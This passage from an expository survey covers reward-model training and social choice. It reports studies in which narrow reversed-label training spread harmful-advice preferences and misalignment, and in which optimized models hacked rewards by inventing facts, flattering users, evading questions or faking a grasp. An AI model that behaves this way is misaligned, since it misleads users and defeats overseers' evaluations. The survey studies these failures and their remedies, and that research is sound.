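Averaged over the seven domains outside the training data, the preference for harm rose from 0 to 86.0 percent after medical training and to 97.3 percent after financial training. The Qwen-based model's averages were 90 and 95 percent. After medical training, the Llama-based model preferred harm in only 55 percent of relationship pairs. With 100 pairs, that is indistinguishable from guessing, so the training erased the old preference there without clearly installing the opposite one.

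The reversed preferences were weaker than the original ones but still substantial. Before training, sound answers led by 37 points on average, and after medical training harmful answers led by 2.6. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 2.6 points still gives the leading answer a 93 percent chance of being preferred.

The spread probably occurs because the model scores every reply with the same weights. If the model represents the difference between harmful and sound advice similarly across domains, then learning to reward harmful medical advice also leads it to reward harmful legal advice. Preferences learned from ordinary labels extend to new topics through the same mechanism.

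The control shows that narrow training alone does not reverse the preference for sound advice. After politeness training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5 percent of all pairs. Some of that may come from style, since hedging words were more common in the politer training answers and also in the harmful test answers. Most of these results come from training a small set of added weights. When Puri and Prakash retrained all of the Llama-based model's weights, it preferred the harmful answer in 92.6 percent of all pairs after medical training and 19.4 percent after politeness training.

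A developer who checked only a standard benchmark could easily miss the reversal. On *RewardBench 2*, the Llama-based model lost 4.8 points after financial training and 5.3 after medical training, but both times it still scored higher than the original Qwen-based model. Its accuracy on the safety questions fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, to 89.8 and 85.3 percent. The model had therefore learned to give higher scores to plausible bad advice, but not to every kind of harmful reply.

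The preference also spread less to open-ended questions. Puri and Prakash had a language model write 100 pairs of answers to each of eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Medically trained Llama preferred the harmful answer in 17 percent of these pairs and financially trained Llama in 37 percent. For Qwen, the figures were 24 and 51 percent. The rates varied widely between questions. Financially trained Llama preferred the harmful answer in 90 percent of pairs on a question about a husband, which resembles the advice it was trained on, but in 3 percent on one about historical figures.

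### Reward models and language models

Puri and Prakash gave the same 1,000 pairs to the language models that the reward models were built from. They counted a language model as preferring whichever answer it gave the higher average log probability per token. By this measure, the original Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 24.8 percent of the test pairs. After DPO training, the figure was 66.8 percent for the medical data and 71.2 percent for the financial data. The Llama-based reward model reached 87.6 and 97.6 percent on the same pairs, although the paper also gives the second figure as 95.5. The figure for Qwen's language model rose much less under DPO, from 22.5 percent to about 30.

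Reward models look more vulnerable on these numbers, but the measure may exaggerate the difference. DPO trains a model to change its probabilities relative to their starting values, while the test used the final probabilities. A language model could have learned to favour harmful answers and still rate the sound answer as more probable, because it already strongly tended to write sound advice before training.

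Training affected the models' written answers less than their preferences. On the open-ended questions, models trained directly on the harmful answers gave misaligned replies 1.2 to 8 percent of the time, while models trained by DPO gave no misaligned replies out of 800.

### What changes inside the reward model

Both reward models have a separate scoring head, whose weights w multiply the hidden representation h at the last token. The score therefore depends on the lengths of w and h and the angle between them:

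score = length of w × length of h × cos(angle)

In the original Llama-based model, w has length 0.99 and h has length about 145. Sound answers are at an average angle of 77.9 degrees to w, which gives a score of about 30, and harmful answers are at 92.8 degrees, which gives about −7. The difference is the original 37-point lead of sound answers over harmful ones.

After medical training, w and the lengths had hardly changed, but sound answers lay at 90.0 degrees and harmful ones at 89.0, giving scores of about 0 and 2.6. The training had brought the two groups so close together that a difference of one degree put the harmful answers ahead.

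Politeness training also shrank the gap, from 14.9 degrees to 1.2, but left the sound answers ahead. Puri and Prakash conclude that narrow training compresses the representations whatever its content, and that harmful labels then reverse the order of the two groups. The timing fits this account. After 10 of the 63 training steps, about 70 percent of the gap had gone, but the medically trained model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8 percent of pairs.

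A reversal may not require the compression. DPO reversed the Llama language model's preferences on most pairs while increasing the angle between its representations of sound and harmful answers from 19 degrees to more than 50. A developer who did see the range of scores shrink would know that narrow training had taken place, but would have to check the rankings to find out whether it had done damage.

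### How much the experiment establishes

Puri and Prakash reversed every label on purpose, so their experiment measures how far a narrow preference can spread, not how often one occurs in ordinary preference data. The closest natural case might be a topic on which respondents like reassuring advice because they cannot tell that it is wrong. Nobody has established what number and proportion of such answers would produce the same effect. No people judged the test pairs, so the reversal is relative to advice that a language model wrote to be sound.

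The evidence is also limited to two reward models from one developer, and mostly to single training runs. Puri and Prakash did not use a reversed reward model to train a language model. Doing so could plausibly damage the language model, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject made language models misaligned much more broadly.

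### Honest answers from people with different aims

Reversals can also arise when every respondent answers honestly and the model fits their answers as well as it can. Siththaranjan and colleagues traced these cases to what they called hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the respondent's identity, the instructions they were following, facts that only they could see, and passing lapses of judgment.

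Their proof that Bradley-Terry fitting reproduces the Borda count lets us predict what pooling does to hidden context. Suppose people compare three replies, X, Y and Z, and value them as follows. The last column gives the chance that a random respondent prefers the reply to one drawn at random from the three, counting a tie as half.

| Reply | Worth to 60% of people | Worth to 30% | Worth to 10% | Average worth | Borda share |
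|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has more than twice the average worth of Y, and 60 percent of people prefer it to Y. The fitted reward nevertheless ranks Y first. With free scores and unlimited data, it predicts that only 46 percent prefer X to Y. Y ranks first because 90 percent of people prefer it to Z, while only 60 percent prefer X to Z. This ranking contradicts both the welfare standard and a straight majority vote, whereas the result in the Pell Grant case matched the majority's preference.

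This happens because the Borda count replaces each person's valuation of a reply with its rank among that person's options. Most people value X at 10, but it gets no more credit than if they valued it at 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that discounting extreme valuations is sometimes desirable, because a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

Copeland's rule would avoid this particular reversal, because it puts X first when X beats both rivals by majority. It can be computed from the shares of people who prefer each reply in each pair, so a developer can train a pairwise preference model and choose the voting rule afterwards. The choice is limited, though, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count can be computed from pairwise shares.

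Pooling is safe if people's valuations differ from the average by random amounts that are independent and equally variable for every option. The fitted order then matches the order of average worth. The example does not meet this condition, because valuations of X vary widely and valuations of Z do not vary at all. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers people whose tastes differ but who share a concern for safety. It proves that a pooled reward with unlimited data keeps the true order on pairs that the paper defines as consistent. Both guarantees rest on the Borda result, so they can fail when options share weights.

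### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward

To test the theory on language model replies, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both together. They then tested the models on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. Each prompt was paired with one safe reply and one harmful one. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply higher, and its accuracy on new helpfulness comparisons.

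| Training data | Prefers harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The models trained for a single aim performed close to chance on the other aim, so they had not learned its opposite. The combined model was right about most of the jailbreaks, but on a quarter of them it ranked a reply that a judge of harmlessness would reject above the alternative. Helpfulness seems to have outweighed harm in those cases, since a refusal is rarely helpful.

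The researchers had to create some of this conflict themselves. With the original labels, the request indicated which aim applied, so the context was not really hidden from a reward model. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original aim, it agreed with the human label only 63 percent of the time, a rate they describe as similar to that between researchers and annotators in the original project. The experiment shows what happens when aims are mixed and unrecorded, but not that the original data had that problem to the same degree.

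### Distributional preference learning

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed is distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each option a range of possible values instead of one score. In the simpler version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. The chance that option a beats option b is then

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

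where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and training makes the observed answers as probable as possible. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

A large σ is meant to indicate that an option's value depends on something hidden. The first test was an artificial problem in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number, but from 0.8 upwards, half the people value an option at twice its number and the rest value it at zero. The average value still rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count ranks 0.9 level with 0.4. Ordinary fitting closely followed the Borda count, while the new method gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

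The method also yields a summary for a whole data set:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

An r² near 1 means the visible text explains nearly all the variation in worth. In the simpler version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data revealed the mixing, even though the method used no information about it.

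A developer can then rank options cautiously, by a value that each is very likely to exceed. The researchers used the 1st percentile of each option's distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ in the simpler version. Suppose a jailbroken reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The jailbroken reply ranks higher by mean, but its cautious score is −0.33 and the refusal's is 0.30, so the cautious ranking puts the refusal first.

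With cautious ranking, the ten-value version ranked the harmful reply higher on 25 of the 187 jailbreak prompts (13.4 percent) and the simpler version on 38 (20.3 percent), compared with 47 (25.1 percent) for ordinary fitting. The simpler version's improvement is small enough that it could be chance. Helpfulness accuracy fell by about two points for both versions. Without cautious ranking, both did worse than ordinary fitting, at 32.1 and 30.5 percent, so the benefit came from cautious ranking.

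The method can miss a disagreement altogether. When two groups of equal size have exactly opposite preferences about caution, as in the earlier example, equal means explain the even splits perfectly, so σ can take any value, including one close to zero.

### Later findings about pooled answers

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* showed that a small change in how often people are shown each reply can change which one the pooled reward ranks highest, even with unlimited data. In its example, there are two equally common types of user. One type values three replies at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second reply has the highest average value. If the third reply makes up 2 percent of the replies shown, and the other two are equally common, the pooled reward ranks the second reply highest. If the third reply makes up 4 percent, it ranks the first reply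 highest.

Pooling can also favour options that few people rank first. In another example from the same paper, one type of user wants long summaries, another wants short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average worth but come first in the pooled ranking. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs an example of the opposite error, in which the Borda count rejects the option with the highest total worth, an option that is never the best on any single question.

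Such cases also occur in real survey data. The first paper used a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four possible answers as options and estimated how much each was worth to Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The pooled method ranked first an answer that was no group's favourite, although "not at all likely" had the highest average worth. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed the pooled winner. The researchers selected this question as an illustration, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. Their estimates of worth depend on their model of how people choose.

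Keeping the trained language model close to the original one, as developers normally do, can make the loss much greater. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proved that the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward learning then grows exponentially with β, the measure of how consistently people answer. The distortion has no limit if the sampling of the two replies in each comparison is correlated. Because these are worst cases and the theory leaves out generalization between prompts, the results can't be used to estimate the loss in a typical system.

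### Values that come from the pretrained model

All these reversals start from respondents' answers, but for many new options those answers provide little guidance. A reward model for text usually begins as a language model, so what that model learned from its training text can guide its scores for those options instead.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) measured this in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

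On the 27 questions that asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring replies, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. On another 27 questions that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models had consistent values.

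The same difference exists in the language models before anyone trains them on preferences. Christian and colleagues compared the log probabilities that two models assign to each word, giving more weight to words that either model was likely to produce, to find the replies that most distinguish the models. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was. The gap generally widened with model size, so using larger models is unlikely to remove it.

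The ten public reward models also differed in their preference data. To separate the effect of the base model from that of the data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a data set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed only during about the first third of training. On another collection, the gap became small after roughly 100,000 preferences. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000.

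Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That team's method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too. How much data is enough therefore depends on the training method and the base model, and probably also on the value being tested, since the controlled experiments covered only agency and communion.

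One-word replies are an unusual test, although earlier work found similar patterns in replies of several tokens. The researchers did not ask the original respondents whether they would choose love or freedom, so the study does not show which models were wrong. But if two reward models learn from the same answers and rank a pair in opposite ways, one of them must contradict the majority of respondents, unless respondents are evenly split. To check for such errors, a developer could train reward models from two different base models and ask respondents about the pairs the models rank differently.

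The check would miss any leaning that the base models share. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the opinions of people in 60 demographic groups. For each survey question, Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into shares and measured how closely these matched each group's shares. On US opinion surveys, the models had similar rankings of which groups they matched best, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Adding descriptions of a target group to the prompt did not remove the biases.

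Shared pretraining text or similar preference data could explain this agreement, since the study did not vary them separately. The measure may also contribute, because a reward model whose scores are close together gives every answer a similar share, which will resemble any group whose opinions are evenly spread.

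## Choosing the best-scoring new option

Developers rarely need a reward model's whole ranking. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes n replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning similarly makes high-scoring replies more frequent. Both methods depend on the few options at the top of the ranking, whose scores are disproportionately likely to be too high.

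Suppose a developer has 1,000 new options whose true values to respondents follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the values, and each option's score is its value plus its error. This model ranks 75 percent of random pairs correctly, which is similar to the accuracy of real reward models on held-out comparisons.

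The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. Because the variances of values and errors add, scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the top score averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Values and errors have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of any score. The top-scoring option therefore has an average true value of 2.29, which is much better than a random option's average of 0 but worse than the best available option's average of 3.24. The top-scoring option is overrated with probability 1,000/1,001, compared with 1/2 for a random option.

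Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When values and errors are normal, independent and average zero,

expected value of an option with score s = s × (variance of values) / (variance of values + variance of errors)

With a million options, the top-scoring option has an average score of 6.88 and an average true value of 3.44. Under these assumptions, searching through more options always raises the average true value of the top-scoring option, but it also widens the gap between that option's score and its true value.

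### When a few options have much larger errors

If 10 of the 1,000 options are unlike anything in the training data and their errors have a standard deviation of 5, one of these ten gets the top score about 87 percent of the time.

| Options | Average top score | Average true value of that option |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, no errors | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000, ordinary errors | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 990 with ordinary errors, 10 with large ones | 8.0 | 0.6 |

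The ten unusual options raise the top score but remove most of the benefit of choosing the option with that score. Accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75.0 to 74.7 percent, so an ordinary test would barely show the problem.

Large errors are likely far from the training data because, as the linear examples showed, a small mistake in the weights causes an error in the score that grows with distance. A search for the highest score favours the options whose scores are most inflated by this error.

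Large errors can also come from heavy tails, where the chance of an error greater than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. With normal values and errors, a score of 10 most likely combines a value near 5 with an error near 5, because two fairly unusual numbers are more probable than one extremely unusual number. With heavy-tailed errors, it more likely combines an ordinary value with a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average value of options scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises.

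Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which pursuing the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of value produce the weak version.

When the errors in scores depend on the options' true values, they can produce the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for high scores lowers true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the least valuable options have the largest errors. Values in this case average 1 and cannot fall below 0. If the chance of an error greater than x falls as 1/x², options scoring above 20 have an average value of about 0.0025.

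Light tails do not guarantee safety either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, values are standard normal, options valued between −1 and 1 have widely spread normal errors, and all other options have none. Errors average zero at every value, but mediocre options with large errors take all the highest scores. The average value of the top options then approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre options those valued near 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score.)

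### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers usually try to keep a language model close to the replies on which its reward model is reliable. They do this by penalizing drift, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that the trained model writes. Here π₀(y) is the probability of a reply before training and π(y) its probability after. This quantity is also called the KL divergence. For a given prompt, training then aims to maximize

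average of r(y) − τ × drift

where r is the reward and τ is the price of drift. Halpern and colleagues give the solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

τ log Z − τ × (drift of π from π*)

Drift is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

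The exponential makes small errors matter. If one reply's score is too high by e, its odds against any other reply are too high by a factor of exp(e/τ). In the ibuprofen example, the fourth person's single answer gave G, the near-empty reply, a lead of 1.0 over D. Suppose the language model originally wrote D a hundred times as often as G. After training with τ at 1, it would still write D about 37 times as often as G, but with τ at 0.1, it would write G about 220 times as often as D.

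A correct ranking may not be enough, because the formula barely changes the probabilities when the scores are nearly equal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking of replies is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, but can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

### Low average error and high regret

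Regret measures how much a developer loses by training a model on an imperfect reward. It is how much lower that model scores than one trained directly on the true values, when both are scored on the penalized objective using those values.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where error is low and regret is high. A language model almost always writes a good reply, worth 0, and occasionally writes one of several bad replies, worth −1. The judge that supplies the reward correctly scores the good reply 0, but scores each bad one above it. Suppose 1 percent of replies are bad and the judge scores them 1. The judge's average squared error is then only 0.04, but training raises the share of bad replies to 2.7 percent with τ at 1, 60 percent with τ at 0.2, and 99.6 percent with τ at 0.1.

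*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that if the data distribution is fixed and covers every option, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret. The error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest option, because otherwise it could all fall on that option. For language models, this condition can't realistically be met, since almost every possible reply is extremely rare.

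Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that makes the role of the data explicit:

regret ≤ (1/(2τ)) × coverage factor × variance of the reward's error on the labelled replies

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a reply's probability under an optimized model to its probability among the labelled replies. The optimized models are the trained model, the ideal one and a series of models between them. In the example with τ at 0.2, the trained model produces bad replies 60 times as often as the starting model, so the factor is at least 60 if the labelled replies came from the starting model.

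### How true value rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of respondents. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to score the results.

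At first, the large model's scores rose along with the small model's. Later they fell, while the small model's continued to rise. If d is the square root of drift, these curves describe the gain in the large model's score:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

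They attribute most of the decline to replies moving outside the reward model's training data, because the independent normal errors in the first example could never cause a decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models to study how the peak in true reward depends on the amount of data, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They generated preferences with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used the trained models to select from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest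 reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root did not.

Their theory shows how slow this is. It limits the gain to

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the permitted drift and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1 and no limit on drift, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. However, the theory assumes that replies' values are independent, so comparisons reveal nothing about replies outside the data. A reward model that generalizes well through features could exceed this ceiling. The experiments are better evidence on that point, because they used new prompts.

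Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained three families of language models by reinforcement learning. Between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in reward did not correspond to a gain in true quality, as measured by two stronger reward models. The reward models used for training were equally accurate but had different weaknesses. One gave higher scores to confident details, and language models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and language models trained on it avoided answering factual questions 67 to 98 percent of the time.

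Dandapanthula and colleagues studied flattery with Qwen3.8-27B, which answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The judge was a copy of the same model instructed to reward agreement with the user. Since each question had only two answers, they could calculate the effect of training exactly. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time. Optimizing against the judge raised this to 6 percent with τ at 1, 13 percent at 1/2, 38 percent at 1/4 and 90 percent at 1/8.

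Methods without a separate reward model have the same weakness. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO also gets worse as drift increases, sometimes during the first pass through the training data.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their errors cancel out. How well this works depends on how much of the error they share. In the first example, with 1,000 options, replacing one reward model with five equally good ones raises the chosen option's average value from 2.29 to 2.96 if their errors are independent. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five, the value rises to 2.56, and if all the variance is common, it stays at 2.29.

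*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title using the kind of synthetic setup that Gao and colleagues introduced. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues later concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it. A plausible reason is that the reward models share errors, such as biases inherited from a common base model, so combining reward models built on different base models should help.

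Pessimistic scoring ranks each option by a low estimate of its value, such as its score minus twice the standard deviation of its error. In the example with ten unusual options, this subtracts 2 from the ordinary scores and 10 from the unusual ones. The chosen option's average value rises from 0.6 to about 2.2, close to the 2.3 achieved when all errors were ordinary. But the developer has to know which scores are unreliable. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a common sign of an unreliable score, but it doesn't appear when all the models make the same mistake.

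The theoretical case for pessimism is that its guarantee requires data on fewer replies. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares it with simply choosing the highest score, whose guarantee requires data on every reply that some reward function under consideration would rank first. Pessimism's guarantee requires data only on a truly best reply. If the starting model writes that reply once in 50 attempts, the coverage term in pessimism's guarantee is 50, however many strange replies exist. However, pessimism is harder to implement, according to the paper.

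### Limits on drift

Limiting drift relies on the reward model being reliable near the starting model, with large errors rare there. Kwa and colleagues prove that this approach fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a reply from the starting model scores above t is 1/t³. Changing the model so that one reply in 100,000 scores above a million could raise the average score by at least 10, with a drift of only about 0.0003. With normally distributed scores, raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a drift of 50.

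The evidence so far suggests that this extreme case is uncommon. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would cause a drift of about 13. They could not search all possible text, and they could observe only the scores, not the errors. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues observed comes from errors that depend on value, which a drift penalty does not reliably correct.

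Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, it did not improve the true score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A drift limit is still useful if the developer stops near the peak of the true score, but finding that peak requires some measure of true value. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted drift in proportion to log M, so that a larger data set allows a little more optimization.

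### Fresh comparisons on optimized replies

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the replies that optimization favours. In the trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge wherever they had a label, with τ at 1/4. With 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still 33 percent, because 97 percent of those answers were correct and revealed little about the judge's mistake. The same number of labels on answers from a model optimized against the judge reduced the error rate to 4.8 percent.

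A method called envelope sampling reduced it further, to 2.1 percent. It draws replies from the optimized model but keeps the less probable ones more often. This matters when a judge overrates several kinds of reply by different amounts. In a simulation with four such kinds, the optimized model mostly produced the most overrated one, so labeling its replies left the other three uncorrected, while envelope sampling found all four.

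A second experiment used a judge that rewarded complete medical notes, even when they contained invented measurements such as blood pressure. Before training, 1.6 percent of notes had at least three invented measurements. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the model on the judge's scores. After training, the share was 19.8 percent when the eight notes came from the original model and 1.0 percent when they came from envelope sampling. In a shorter training run, notes taken directly from the optimized model worked about as well as envelope sampling. The figures combine only three runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the notes in place of physicians.

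Developers can also repeat the process, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons each time. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance d into k rounds adds βd × log k to the final true score, assuming that the constants in the reinforcement learning curve stay the same and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. Four rounds add 1.39βd, and sixteen add twice that. The survey likewise reports experiments in which retraining slowed the decline, with smaller gains in each round.

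Wang and colleagues found that frequent checks by the developer with mild penalties worked better than rare checks with severe ones, when the expected penalty was the same. Random checks were as efficient as targeted ones, possibly because random samples from a model in training already include the replies it has learned to overuse.

Fresh comparisons help only if the people making them can recognize the reward model's mistakes. An invented blood pressure of 120/80 looks normal to anyone who doesn't check it against the conversation. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

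## Asking people about the new options

A language model can write an option that nobody has seen and predict how each respondent will rate it. If the respondents then rate it, researchers can compare the predictions with the actual ratings, which is the most direct test of whether an aggregate is faithful. The Pittsburgh food charity predicted votes on a list of existing organizations, but in later projects the options can be any statement a language model might write.

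### Writing a few statements to represent everyone

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a way to summarize a population's opinions in a short list, or slate, of statements. It relies on two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns that person's rating of the statement.
- A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

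The statement only has to please one person if r is 1, but it has to please everyone if r is the number of people in the set.

To represent 100 people with five statements, the process starts with a generative query about all of them, with r set to 20. It assigns the resulting statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, then does the same with the remaining 80, and so on.

Fish and colleagues prove that the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This rules out, for example, any group of 20 or more people who all rate some other statement at least 5 but rate their assigned statements below 5. Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which any member received a statement. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so the other statement's 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The process chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least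 as high. Everyone who received it therefore rates it 5 or more, including the group's member, who was supposed to rate it below 5.

The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody has written, but it assumes perfect answers to both queries. In practice, GPT-4o supplied the answers. To test its predictions, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and to rate how well five example statements captured those views, from 0 (very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally). GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their ratings of the other four statements.

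The average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. This figure was 87.4 percent for two statements rated by the same person and 83.3 percent for two people rating the same statement. A predictor based only on each statement's popularity would do no better than chance on the same-statement comparisons. One that also used how generous each person's ratings tend to be might do well on both kinds of comparison, but Fish and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

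The full process produced three statements that supported legal abortion, one that opposed it and one in between. A fresh sample of 100 people rated them, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 rated the statement they were matched to 5 or 6. The figure was 78 for a simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the responses in one prompt and asked for a slate, so the full process's advantage could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the slate represented the population, but only the held-out ratings test the system's predictions directly, because those predictions were not about the people in the fresh sample.

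For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a final vote. Participants would rate the slate alongside statements written by other participants. They would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group grounds for complaint.

### How prediction errors weaken the guarantee

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when the queries return imperfect answers. In their version the slate has a word limit, and a statement that uses a fifth of the words needs the support of a fifth of the people. They describe the errors with four numbers:

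- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- γ is the fraction of the best statement's supporters that the generated statement is sure to attract.
- δ is how many levels lower those supporters may rate the generated statement.
- μ is the fraction of the permitted length within which the generative query searches properly, since GPT-4o tended to write less than the limit allowed.

The process then still rules out complaints from any group that is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual minimum size and whose members all fall more than 2β + δ levels short. If β is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, a usual minimum of 20 people rises to 28, and each of them must be more than two levels worse off.

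β counts twice because the model can overrate the statement that a person received and also underrate the better one. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process using such queries can guarantee a smaller shortfall than 2β + δ. Since β has to cover the largest error, the average of 0.93 that Fish and colleagues measured is not enough to calculate it. If even a few predictions are wrong by three levels on their scale, the guarantee rules out nothing, because no two ratings differ by more than six. In simulations with random errors, however, the slates were much better than the guarantee requires.

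Boehmer and colleagues also built a working system, PROSE, which needs only some unstructured text from each person. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's slates had higher average ratings than those of four simpler methods, but the ratings came from GPT-4o, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE. The two prompts were meant to measure the same preferences, but their ratings were fairly weakly correlated, so it is unclear how closely either set matches the ratings these people would give.

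### The Habermas Machine

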